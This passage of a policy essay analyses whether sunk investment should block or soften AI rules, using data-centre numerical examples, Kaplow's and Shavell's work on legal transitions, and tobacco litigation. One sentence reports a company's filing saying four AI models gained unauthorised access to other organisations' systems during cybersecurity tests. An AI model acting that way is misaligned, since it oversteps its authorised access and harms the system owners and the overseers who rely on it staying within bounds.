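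Investors can reply that American officials were encouraging them to build. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation could destroy the AI industry in its early days. A company that started building that year could reasonably have expected light federal regulation for the rest of the administration. But data centres can last for decades, and the company had less reason to expect the same from later presidents, the states or Europe.

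Whether everyone should share the cost also depends on where the danger comes from. If the centre was doing $6bn of harm, other people were bearing that harm until the rule stopped it. But a limit on total compute, imposed because other companies might train dangerous models, could idle a data centre that only ever ran weather forecasts. Its owner would have a much better case for compensation than a developer whose own model was unsafe, because it would be paying to protect the public from a risk it had not created.

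### Whether clear rules attract investment

A lack of rules can discourage investment, just as the hold-up argument says new rules can. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The data-centre example shows when he would be right. Suppose the government will decide next year whether to introduce the $8bn rule, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that it will. If the company builds now, its expected profit is $0.4bn. If it waits and builds only if there is no rule, its expected profit is $1.2bn, because it has a 60% chance of making $2bn. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs it more than $0.8bn.

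Suppose the government instead announces a milder rule today, which costs the owner $1bn. The company can count on a $1bn profit and has no decision to wait for, so it builds at once. But if the government announces the $8bn rule today, the company never builds. Announcing a rule early helps investment when the rule is milder than investors feared, or when waiting for the decision was the main thing holding them back.

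Abiri's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Firms that took part raised 15% more funding, and those that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The second figure is weak evidence, because firms that can pass a regulator's tests probably had better prospects to begin with. A sandbox also helps firms get to market, while a capability ceiling would keep some products off it. OpenAI told a British government consultation that developers consider regulatory clarity when choosing where to train models, but Abiri himself notes that industry often uses the phrase to mean minimal oversight.

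Uncertainty about rules has not made AI developers wait so far. Several rivals are racing to release better models, so a developer may lose far more by waiting a year than it would gain by knowing the rules first.

Certainty also has a cost for the government, as Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) show for subsidies in *Providing Certainty*. In their example, a firm can spend 6 on a project that earns it 1 in each of two periods, so it needs an expected subsidy of at least 4 to invest at the start. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 in good times and 2 in bad times, which are equally likely. Paying 8 in good times and nothing in bad times would have the lowest expected cost, 4, but the firm would wait and invest only if times were good. If the government can't make the subsidy depend on when the firm invests, it has to promise 5 in good times and 3 in bad times. The firm then invests immediately,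 but the expected cost rises to 5.5 because the government must also pay in bad times, when each unit costs twice as much.

For AI, the equivalent of bad times would be the discovery that models are more dangerous than people thought. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have given investors much more certainty, but it would also have stopped states from enforcing new safety rules if a dangerous model had appeared in the third year.

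## The case that past spending gives no reason to drop a rule

Critics of the sunk-investment argument point out that in the data-centre example, the $10bn construction cost is the same with or without the safety rule. They conclude that the government should weigh only the owner's $4bn loss, counted in full, against the harm the rule would prevent.

### What still counts after the money is spent

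Past spending can still matter indirectly, because it can change what it costs to stop. Suppose a government permanently bans new data centres when one company has spent $6bn on a half-built centre and needs $4bn more to finish it. The finished centre would have earned $12bn, so finishing it is worth $8bn to the company, while the unfinished site would sell for only $1bn. The ban therefore costs this company $7bn, but it costs a company that has not started only the $2bn profit it would have made. That is a good reason to treat the two companies differently, but the gap arises because the first company has less left to pay. If it had wasted money and spent $9bn to reach the same stage, the ban would still cost it $7bn.

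Shavell (2008) identifies another way the past matters. Earlier compliance with one rule can reduce the net benefit of changing to another. Suppose old safeguards cost $3bn and prevent $4bn of harm, and newer ones cost $4bn and prevent $6bn. A new data centre should install the newer ones, for a net gain of $2bn instead of $1bn. A centre that already has the old safeguards would pay $4bn to prevent only another $2bn of harm, so it should keep them. The government should exempt that centre from the new rule because its safeguards still work, and should do so even if the owner got them for nothing.

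### Why the argument persuades people anyway

Psychologists have found that many people let money they cannot recover influence their decisions. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) call this the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. They asked students to imagine buying a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and it was too late to sell or return either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

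Another experiment asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to ordinary radar. A rival had just started selling a faster and more economical one. When the airline had spent $10m and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students wanted to pay for the rest. When it had spent nothing and could develop the plane for $1m, only 10 of 60 wanted to go ahead. In a follow-up, students in the first situation also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 out of 100 against 34, though the prospects were the same.

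Arkes and Blumer's test with real money gave a less clear result. They sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15, $13 or $8, assigning the price at random. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.1 tickets each and the others about 3.3. The gap had disappeared by the second half of the season, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. The final sample was only 54 people.

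Later researchers have had mixed results. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a preregistered replication of three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes, reproduced two of them. In one of these, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason. Petrov and colleagues, who studied sunk time, found no support for the idea that the effect grows when people account for time as they do for money. *Sunk cost fallacy*, a reference entry on behavioural economics, cites evidence that more reflective people are less prone to the effect. Studying economics, however, made no difference in Arkes and Blumer's experiments.

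Arkes and Blumer's political example is the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, whose federal funding came up for review in 1981. Senator Denton argued that ending a project after an investment of $1.1bn would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer accept that senators may have had other motives, and a senator may want the jobs a waterway brings to his state. But they think it significant that Denton and a colleague chose to argue from sunk cost, presumably because the two senators expected it to persuade.

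The experiments therefore give a reason to be suspicious when the argument sounds convincing. They cannot show that a particular government dropped a rule because of the sunk-cost effect, since the government may also have considered lost jobs and future earnings. The students were also deciding whether to put more money into their own project with poor prospects, while a regulator decides whether to restrict someone else's profitable project.

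### What AI investors knew

Senator Sanders's reply to the recession question, which Bolt reported on November 30, 2026, was mainly about risk. According to Tangermann, he answered that "maybe they should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology whose own leaders admit that they don't know where it is going and that it could be very dangerous. He agreed that AI significantly affects the American economy, and added, "Reap what you sow."

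The leaders he had in mind have been explicit about the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company repeated the warning to investors in its filing to go public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

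Anthropic also told investors that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. An investor could reasonably infer that governments might step in. The company itself warned that future rules could limit the deployment of its models and that tighter Western regulation could help competitors elsewhere, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*.

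Anthropic has even asked for some rules in its policy framework, which calls for testing models for catastrophic risks and licensing the evaluators. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided other developers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

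The economic version of Sanders's point is that investors who knowingly take a risk are usually paid for it. Suppose the company builds when it thinks there is a 40% chance of the safety rule. It accepts a 40% chance of losing $2bn in return for a 60% chance of making $2bn, all of which it keeps if the rule never comes. If it also wants the government to cover the loss, it is asking for a better bet than the one it took.

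Kaplow (2003) makes a related complaint in *Transition Policy* that people who want relief for losses from legal change seldom discuss taxing the gains. AI developers gained when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the government did not ask them to return any of that gain.

But a warning in a securities filing is weak evidence of how likely investors thought a rule was, because lawyers list remote risks to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The filing also appeared in October 2026, after the company had signed most of the commitments in it. It is also little evidence of what the owner of a data centre rented to hospitals and banks should have expected.

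Whether investors could have foreseen a rule therefore depends on when they spent the money. Someone who paid for chips in 2020 had little warning, while companies that built in 2025 had mixed signals from governments. By August 2026, fourteen states besides New York had considered restrictions on data centres, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. A company that breaks ground in 2027 could hardly claim that a limit on data centres was unforeseeable.

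### Kaplow and moral hazard

Protecting investors from a change in the law might be a mistake even when they deserve sympathy, because protection changes what later investors do. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, developed this argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), an article on changes in the law that affect people who acted under the old one. He argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty. Governments normally leave investors to deal with the risk that customers lose interest or a rival invents something better, and he saw no general reason to treat the risk of a new law differently.

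Kaplow explains the point with floods. People who build beside a river should take into account that it may destroy what they build. If the government pays for flood damage, they ignore part of that cost and build too much in dangerous places. This is moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. He thinks the makers of a product that might turn out to be harmful will likewise invest too much in it if they expect compensation when the government bans it.

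In the data-centre example, suppose that the government will introduce the safety rule if the centre proves dangerous, and that the rule will arrive in time to prevent all the harm. After the $10bn building cost, the owner's expected profit in billions of dollars is 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the probability of the rule. If taxpayers cover part of the owner's $4bn loss, the owner gains but the country as a whole does not, because taxpayers lose whatever the owner receives.

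| Probability of the rule | Owner's expected profit, no relief ($bn) | Half the loss covered ($bn) | All the loss covered ($bn) | Expected result for the country ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1.2 |

Without relief, the company gains or loses the same amount as the country, so it builds only when building is worthwhile. With full relief, it builds even when the rule is 80% likely. The company then expects to gain $2bn, taxpayers expect to pay 0.8 × 4 = $3.2bn, and the country expects to lose $1.2bn. Even covering half the loss would get this centre built. An exemption from the rule would be worse than a payment, because the $6bn of harm would go ahead and the country's expected result would be 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −$2.8bn.

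Investors who dislike risk can buy insurance, which does not have this side effect. If the rule was 80% likely, an insurer would charge at least $3.2bn for a policy that paid $4bn if the rule came, and the company would not build. At 20%, the insurer might charge $0.8bn, leaving the company with a certain profit of $1.2bn. Kaplow adds that big companies rarely need such insurance, because each of their many shareholders bears only a small part of any loss.

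A government can also give companies relief by dropping a rule. If it tends to do so once they have spent enough, they can protect themselves by building quickly. A nuclear industry executive whom Arkes and Blumer quote recommended getting plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

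Suppose there is an 80% chance that the data centre is dangerous, but the company expects the government to back down half the time once the centre is finished. The probability of the rule falls to 40%, so the company expects to make $0.4bn and builds. The country's expected loss is $2bn, because there is also a 40% chance that the centre does $6bn of harm without the rule to stop it (2 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = −2). A government that accepts the sunk-investment argument therefore gives companies a reason to spend more before it can act.

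Kaplow also thinks new rules sometimes charge past investors too little. If a product was dangerous all along and the government has only just found out, he argues that its makers should pay for the earlier harm too. Suppose a dangerous centre does $1bn of harm before the rule arrives. A company that expects to pay for that harm builds only when the probability of danger is below 40%, instead of 50%. The lower cut-off is the right one because it counts the earlier harm. Kaplow would not make companies pay for earlier harm that came from changed circumstances, as when a product interferes with a technology invented after the product went into production.

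Kaplow also regards the fairness argument's appeal to investors' expectations as circular. Whether investors can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments usually provide it, so their expectations cannot settle whether governments should provide it.

### Replies

The analysis depends on investors anticipating the rule. A company that saw no chance of it would have built with or without a promise of relief, so relief could not have distorted its decision. Kaplow recognises that people misjudge risks, and cites evidence that individuals underestimate flood risk, but expects this to matter less for firms. Compensating people for a rule they did not foresee is still risky, because later investors will notice. Kaplow points out that if a government keeps paying for disasters after promising not to, nobody will believe the promise.

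A more serious objection is that governments do not always regulate in good faith. Kaplow's main conclusion depends on the assumptions that new rules are good and that the policy on relief does not affect which rules governments adopt. He later complained that readers had overlooked these qualifications, sometimes because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". If a government bans something harmless, fear of the ban discourages useful production, so relief helps.

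AI companies can point to Anthropic's recent dispute with the government. According to Nolan, the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026 a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The courts' disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from a punishment.

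Kaplow separates ordinary regulation from hold-up by asking whether it would be good for investors to anticipate the measure. If people expect the government to seize dangerous assets, they will buy fewer of them, which is desirable. If they expect it to seize all capital, they will save and invest less. A capability rule aimed at models that help people make pathogens passes this test, while a safety rule invented to force down the price of computing power fails it.

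Some people would go further and make governments pay whenever a rule causes losses, so that officials take the cost seriously. Kaplow answers that officials don't receive the benefits of a rule either. A government that had to pay $4bn from its budget, while the public received the $6bn of benefits, might drop a rule worth having.

The last objection concerns people who never took the risk of investing in AI, such as an electrician who loses work when construction stops. Sanders's answer does not address her loss. Shareholders also cannot easily spread the loss if a rule hits the whole industry at once, because most index funds hold the same companies. Losses could also spread through contracts. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that failing to meet some of its obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and endanger its access to computing power.

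All these losses belong in the calculation. If the safety rule cost the owner $4bn and other people $3bn, the total of $7bn would exceed the $6bn of harm it prevented, and the government should drop the rule or find a milder one. But counting bystanders' losses also gives companies an incentive to borrow more and sign more contracts with one another, because the government is less likely to impose a rule that would hurt more bystanders. A government can weaken that incentive by helping the electrician directly and leaving the owner with the loss.

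## The case for keeping the rule and easing the transition

Supporters of transition relief, meaning any measure that softens a new rule for those who invested under the old one, think past investment should affect when a rule starts, which assets it covers and who pays, but not whether there is a rule. For example, a government could keep a safety rule and help the electricians it affects, while leaving a data centre's owner to bear the loss. Supporters would often help the owner too.

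### Six kinds of relief

Suppose the rule requires the owner of the finished $10bn data centre to carry out a $4bn refit. The refit prevents $6bn of harm over the centre's remaining ten years, or $0.6bn a year. The owner plans to replace its chips in two years anyway, and doing the refit at the same time would cost only $2bn. The government's options then have these costs:

| $bn | Owner | Taxpayers | Harm to the public | Total |
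| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule applies at once | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two years' notice | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Phase-in over two years | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Permanent exemption | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Full compensation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Buyout and closure | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Paying half the cost of an immediate refit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

**Advance notice** means announcing a rule some time before it takes effect, and the public bears the harm in the meantime. Notice is worthwhile here because waiting saves the owner $2bn and costs the public $1.2bn. If the refit cost $4bn whenever the owner did it, the delay would only move a cost from the owner to the public. Notice encourages firms to plan, but it also gives them time to lobby against the rule, and a firm that expects to defeat it has little reason to prepare.

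A phase-in introduces the rule in steps. Suppose the first $1bn of work would prevent half the harm, and the remaining work would cost $3bn now or $1bn in two years. The government can require the first $1bn of work immediately and the rest later, which halves the harm during the wait. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the phase-outs of leaded petrol and of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Both allowed several years for the transition while requiring new production to meet stricter standards.

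**Grandfathering** exempts existing assets or products from a rule that applies to new ones. The word comes from voting laws in the American South that spared men from literacy tests and poll taxes if their grandfathers had voted. Under such an exemption, the owner of an existing centre pays nothing and the public bears the whole $6bn of harm. Competitors who build new centres also lose, because they have to pay for safeguards that the old one lacks. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of its environmental uses, found that it removes the incentive to cut pollution before a rule arrives, though it is sometimes the only workable option.

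With **compensation**, the government applies the rule and pays the owner for its loss. An exemption would leave the owner equally well off but the country $2bn worse off, because the refit costs less than the harm it would prevent. A government may still prefer the exemption, which costs its budget nothing. Compensation also has the moral-hazard problem that Kaplow identified.

**A buyout** goes further, with the government buying the asset to retire it. The owner would want at least the $12bn that the centre would earn, and the government could recover only $3bn by reselling the equipment. The net cost would be at least $9bn, which is too much to pay to prevent $6bn of harm. A buyout makes more sense when no refit would make the asset safe and the harm exceeds $9bn. It also rewards owners who hold out for a higher price.

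**Help with conversion** pays part of the cost of making an asset comply or moving it to another use, such as renting an AI training centre to hospitals. The owner receives the money only if it does the work. But the owner in the example would do the refit without help, because it would still be better off than if it sold the centre. The subsidy would affect its decision only if the refit cost more than $9bn.

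### When to exempt an old asset

Shavell's 2008 article gives another reason for an exemption besides old safeguards that still work. A change can cost far more in a finished building than in a new one, even if the old building had no safeguards. The regulator should compare that cost with the additional harm the change would prevent. If refitting an old data centre costs $4bn and prevents $6bn of harm, the rule should cover it. If the refit prevents only $3bn of harm, the government should exempt the old centre, because the refit would cost $1bn more than the harm it prevents. New centres should still comply if designing in the safeguards from the start costs $1bn and prevents the same $3bn of harm.

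Small changes in the facts can change whether a firm should replace an old safety device. In one of Shavell's examples, the old device leaves a 7% chance of a $700,000 accident. A better device costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5%, which reduces the expected harm by $14,000, so the firm should keep the old one. But if the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance, replacing it costs only $11,000 more than keeping it, and the firm should switch. It should also switch if it could sell the old device for $10,000.

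The same reasoning can give an exemption an end date. Suppose the data centre's refit would prevent $3bn of harm over ten years, or $0.3bn a year. If the owner replaces its chips after two years, the exemption should end then, because the refit would cost $2bn at that point and prevent the remaining $2.4bn of harm.

Shavell's case for exemptions covers only durable precautions, such as a pollution filter or the layout of a building. It does not cover precautions a firm repeats each year, such as inspecting tanks for leaks, because they cost an old firm no more than a new one. By this reasoning, AI developers would not be exempt from testing models before release or reporting incidents, however many data centres they own. Relief would be limited mostly to rules that require changes to buildings and chips.

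Shavell thinks Kaplow's objections to grandfathering apply where firms must pay for all the harm they cause. Such firms already have the right incentives, which an exemption would weaken. When a regulator sets a safety standard instead, it can limit exemptions to firms for which a refit would be wasteful. To do this, it must know what each refit would cost, and Shavell accepts that it will often have to rely on averages. Owners also have a reason to overstate their costs.

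If a regulator can't treat old and new assets differently, Shavell thinks it may be best to leave the law alone until enough firms would gain from a change. This is the closest his analysis comes to the sunk-investment argument, but it is a weak reason to delay AI rules because AI companies haven't yet done most of their forecast spending.

Shavell later gave another reason for softening new rules. In 2008 he agreed with Kaplow that governments generally shouldn't provide relief as a form of insurance, because firms could buy insurance privately. But in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2024), he argues that such insurance is largely unavailable, because a change in the law causes losses for many firms at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat weaker than they would be if firms could insure. This argument is weaker for big AI companies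 if their shareholders can spread the risk.

### The rush to build

An exemption can lead firms to build things they would not have built if nobody had proposed a rule. No company would build a data centre that costs $10bn and earns $9.5bn. But if the government announces that every centre opened after next year must have $1bn of safeguards, builders of later centres will need higher prices to cover that cost, which could raise an exempt centre's earnings by up to $1bn. A company that finishes before the deadline could then earn $10.5bn and make a profit of $0.5bn. Because of this problem, Shavell concludes that exemptions are desirable less often than his basic analysis suggests.

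Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, modeled a similar rush in which companies expect the government to cap a harmful activity and hand out tradable permits in proportion to past use. A company would otherwise expand until one more unit added nothing to its profit, but the prospect of permits leads it to keep expanding until the last unit loses *δωθ*. Here *θ* is the value of the permits an extra unit would bring, *ω* is the probability of the cap, and *δ* converts future money into present value.

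Suppose a government might limit total compute and give companies permits for the chips they already own. If a permit would be worth $10,000 per chip, the probability of the limit is one half and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, a company would buy chips even at a loss of up to $4,500 each. Companies would then own more chips than if nobody had expected a limit. In Costello and Grainger's simulation of 4,898 fishing firms on the high seas, fewer fish remained when firms expected grandfathered fishing rights than when there was no regulation.

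The usual remedy is a cut-off date in the past. Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* recommends basing exemptions on a period before the government announced its plans. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works, because firms in many industries now anticipate such rules, and governments may lack records of what firms did earlier. Governments also don't always use a period before the announcement. The EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and allocated the first permits according to emissions from 2001 to 2004.

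Costello and Grainger suggest reversing the formula to give more free permits to companies that used less. At the right rate, this would make firms behave as if the cap already applied. But the most productive firms might refuse the free permits, carry on as before and buy what they need later. Under a limit on compute, those firms could well be the largest AI companies.

Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs signed a budget in June 2026 that paused new tax breaks for data centres from July 1. The state received 113 applications in the last two weeks, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026). A spokesman for Hobbs said the deadline would not have made anyone build who wasn't already planning to. An industry lobbyist guessed that nearly half the applications came from existing sites and that most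 of the rest came from landowners without tenants or firm plans. The rush was to apply, which is much cheaper than building, and it concerned a subsidy rather than a safety rule.

New York's data center moratorium had no transition period. Governor Hochul's order of July 14 took effect when she signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). It spared projects whose state permit applications were already complete. That prevents a late rush of applications, but a company that had bought land and was still preparing its application got no time to adjust.

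### Old assets that stay in use

Exemptions can also discourage companies from replacing old facilities after the deadline. Suppose a company would gain $0.5bn by replacing an old data centre with a new one. If the rule adds $1bn to the cost of the new centre and nothing to that of the old one, the company keeps the old one. Huber (2019) warns that in extreme cases this can leave more pollution than if the government had done nothing, because investment in cleaner equipment slows. He calls the exemption of American coal plants the most notorious example.

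Shavell thinks the exemption for those plants should have had a time limit, or that owners should have had to justify keeping it. Old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and safeguards improve, so the case for an exemption usually weakens with time.

Another option is to end the exemption when the owner modifies the asset. Shavell notes that owners may then avoid worthwhile improvements. For example, a factory owner might not build a staff cafeteria if doing so would end the factory's exemption.

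Data-centre moratoria differ in how they treat existing centres. Anne Arundel County in Maryland adopted a 15-month moratorium that exempts their expansion (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*), which gives companies a reason to add to old sites. The bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate would stop both the construction of new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones, so finished centres could keep running, but with ageing chips.

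Generous exemptions for existing firms can also defeat a strict rule by discouraging new firms, so that few are left to meet the standard. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011) make this point in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*. They argue that governments should choose the standard and the relief together, and sometimes accept a milder rule for new firms in exchange for less relief for existing ones.

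### Valuing the loss

Compensation avoids these problems with old assets, but the government has to decide how much to pay. The $4bn loss in the example is easy to calculate because the example states the centre's future earnings. In practice the government would have to compare two forecasts of earnings, one with the rule and one without, and the owner would know much more about both than the government. An owner who persuaded the government that the centre would have earned $15bn without the rule, instead of $12bn, would raise its claim from $4bn to $7bn.

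Construction costs are easier to check, since the owner has invoices, but they don't measure the loss the rule caused. Refunding the $10bn would leave the owner $6bn better off than if there had been no rule. The forecasts are especially uncertain for AI because revenue is growing so fast. A claim assuming that Anthropic keeps growing at its latest rate would be many times larger than one based on its current sales.

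Selling to the government doesn't remove the difficulty. Costello and Grainger note that New Zealand once gave fishing companies more rights than it wanted them to use and then had to buy some back.

### Models and data centres

AI developers replace their models within months, so an exemption for existing models may lose most of its effect without being repealed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a tally by the research group Epoch AI of 30 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, six of them released in the previous two months. If a rule had exempted those 30 and releases had continued at the same pace, the models under the rule would have outnumbered the exempt ones after about ten months. Customers would also have been moving to the newer models. The EU's AI Act gives existing models a grace period instead of a permanent exemption.

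Models with freely downloadable weights stay in circulation after their developers have moved on, and a developer could keep training an exempt model and call it the same one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests avoiding this relabeling by regulating the firm and all its models, since the frontier moves too fast for individual models to be a good basis for rules. A deadline for models could also lead developers to cut testing short so they can release a model before the rule starts.

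Data centres last much longer. Some proposed compute rules would require chips that can prove to an outside authority that they comply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that chips without this feature will keep running for a substantial period, leaving a large share of the world's compute outside the rule. It argues that such a rule would still be worthwhile because each new generation of chips would have to comply.

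How long a safety exemption lasts depends on what the government exempts. Buildings can outlast servers by decades, so one data centre could hold six or seven generations of chips. Arizona's data-centre tax breaks last 10 to 20 years, and DMA, a tax consultancy, says tenants of buildings the state had already approved can still claim them. A safety exemption that worked the same way could cover chips not yet designed when the rule passed. An exemption for only the chips already installed would run out in about six years.

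## Does the law protect money already spent? The tobacco cases

A company that has invested under the old rules can ask a court for protection as well as lobby a minister. Tobacco companies have gone to court many times, and the clearest ruling they received concerned a small factory in Scotland.

### The factory in East Kilbride

In 1984 United States Tobacco wanted a base outside America for making Skoal Bandits, sachets of snuff that users hold between cheek and gum. According to the Divisional Court's judgment in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, Ex parte United States Tobacco* (1990), British government departments encouraged the company to build in Scotland and offered it a grant. It opened a factory at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, in 1985 and received £193,357. A minister played down the government's part, telling Parliament that the company had decided on commercial grounds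 to manufacture in Europe and was eligible for the normal regional support (Hansard, 1985).

Both sides knew the product was dangerous. In January 1984 the government's expert committee on cancer-causing chemicals advised that oral snuff caused mouth cancer, although it was less harmful overall than smoking. The government passed this advice on to the company, but still offered it financial assistance in November 1984. In April 1985 the company agreed not to market the snuff to anyone under 18.

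On June 17, 1986, the same committee advised the government to ban the product. No significant new evidence had appeared, but the members had changed their assessment of the old evidence. Ministers kept the advice from the company and continued to discuss marketing terms with it while it invested further in its British business. They announced a proposed ban in February 1988 but did not tell the company about the advice until that October. The ban took effect on March 13, 1990.

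The company asked the court to quash the ban and order an inquiry into damages. Its investment argument was that it had a legitimate expectation, which in English law means an expectation that a government's conduct has created and a court may protect. Ministers had encouraged it to build, paid it a grant and thanked it for its cooperation, so it expected to stay in business as long as it kept to the marketing agreement and no stronger evidence of harm emerged. It did not say that anyone had promised this outright.

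The judges rejected the argument. Parliament had given the minister a power to protect the public, and Lord Justice Taylor held that the minister's earlier favourable treatment of one company could not limit his use of that power. He called it "absurd" to think that a moral obligation to one firm could outweigh the public interest. Mr Justice Morland added that a government may change its health policy even when the scientific evidence has not changed.

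But the company won the case on other grounds. The minister had a legal duty to consult the people whom the ban would affect, and the judges held that he owed this company unusual candour because the government had encouraged its business, the ban fell almost entirely on it, and the effect on it would be catastrophic. The minister had nevertheless refused to show the company the committee's advice, saying that he did not disclose what his professional advisers told him. On December 21, 1990, the judges found this unfair and quashed the ban. They awarded the company its legal costs but no damages. The company's investment had affected the procedure the minister had to follow, but not his power to make the rule.

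The victory lasted two years, until ministers banned the product again in *The Tobacco for Oral Use (Safety) Regulations 1992*, which took effect on January 1, 1993. This time they were carrying out a European directive that required every member state to ban it. The new ban was worse for the factory. Another court had ruled in April 1990 that the company could still make snuff in Britain for export, but now it was losing its European customers too.

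The company's strongest complaint was about the money it spent between June 1986 and February 1988, when it increased its investment without knowing that the government's experts wanted a ban. When it built the factory, it knew about the cancer risk and had no promise that the product would stay legal. Damages for that later spending would have matched the government's fault more closely than quashing the rule did. A government that subsidised a data centre while hiding its experts' advice to restrict what ran there would be open to the same complaint.

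The factory employed 20 people when ministers confirmed the ban, according to The Herald, so the grant came to about £9,700 a job. The local MP, Adam Ingram, did not oppose the ban but said he would ask ministers about compensation for the employees and encourage the company to make something more acceptable. According to Hansard (1988), a minister had already told MPs that the company could apply for grants for other projects and would have to repay the old one only if it had broken its conditions.

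English courts later became more willing to protect expectations. In the *Coughlan* case of 1999, the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home after promising its severely disabled residents that they could live there for life. The promise was explicit, only a few people had received it, and keeping it would cost the authority only money. A company resisting a safety rule would struggle to meet these conditions. It rarely has an explicit promise, and keeping one would mean that the public continued to bear the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

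### Foreign investors and the state's police powers

Foreign investors can often also seek compensation through arbitration, because many countries have signed treaties that let each other's investors bring claims if the government expropriates their property or treats them unfairly. The best-known tobacco case of this kind is *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* (2016), which Philip Morris brought through its Swiss companies under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, handled the case.

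From 2008, Uruguay let companies sell only one version of each cigarette brand, because smokers thought versions such as Marlboro Gold were safer than others even after the government banned words like "light". Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its 13 products. In 2009 the government also required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack, up from 50%. Philip Morris asked the arbitrators to order Uruguay to withdraw both rules and pay damages or, failing that, to pay it at least $22.3m.

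The arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim because the company had lost too little. Its Uruguayan business had become more profitable since 2011, and it complained only that profits would otherwise have been higher. The arbitrators held that a rule that merely reduces profits is not expropriation as long as the investment keeps sufficient value. By that reasoning, the owner of the data centre in the example would have a weak claim, since it keeps $8bn of the $12bn it expected to earn.

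Philip Morris had tried to avoid this by treating each product as a separate investment, so that each of the seven it withdrew was a total loss. Uruguay answered that if a government seizes one of an investor's 13 buildings, it has expropriated that building, but if a general rule forbids the use of seven of them because of asbestos, a tribunal should ask what the rule did to the value of the whole investment. The arbitrators agreed that they should look at the business as a whole in this case, partly because the company had responded to the rule by changing prices across all its brands. An AI developer that had to withdraw one model would face the same difficulty, because it might have lost everything it spent on that model but would still have its other models, its customers and its chips.

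The arbitrators also relied on the doctrine of police powers, which would apply even to much larger losses. Under this doctrine, a state does not owe compensation for losses caused by a genuine, non-discriminatory rule that protects public welfare, such as health or safety. The arbitrators found that tribunals had accepted this fairly consistently since 2000, for example when they rejected claims over California's ban on MTBE, a harmful fuel additive, and Canada's ban on lindane, an insecticide. Some newer treaties include the principle but allow rare exceptions. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada has one for measures whose impact is so severe, given their purpose, that they are manifestly excessive.

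Investment treaties have their own version of legitimate expectations. The arbitrators held that such expectations come from specific undertakings that a state makes to induce someone to invest, not from general laws. An investor should find out beforehand how the rules might change, and a cigarette maker could only have expected them to get stricter. Uruguay was the first country to allow only one version of each brand, but the arbitrators held that the treaty did not prevent a state from doing something new. This matters for AI because many proposed rules would be the first of their kind.

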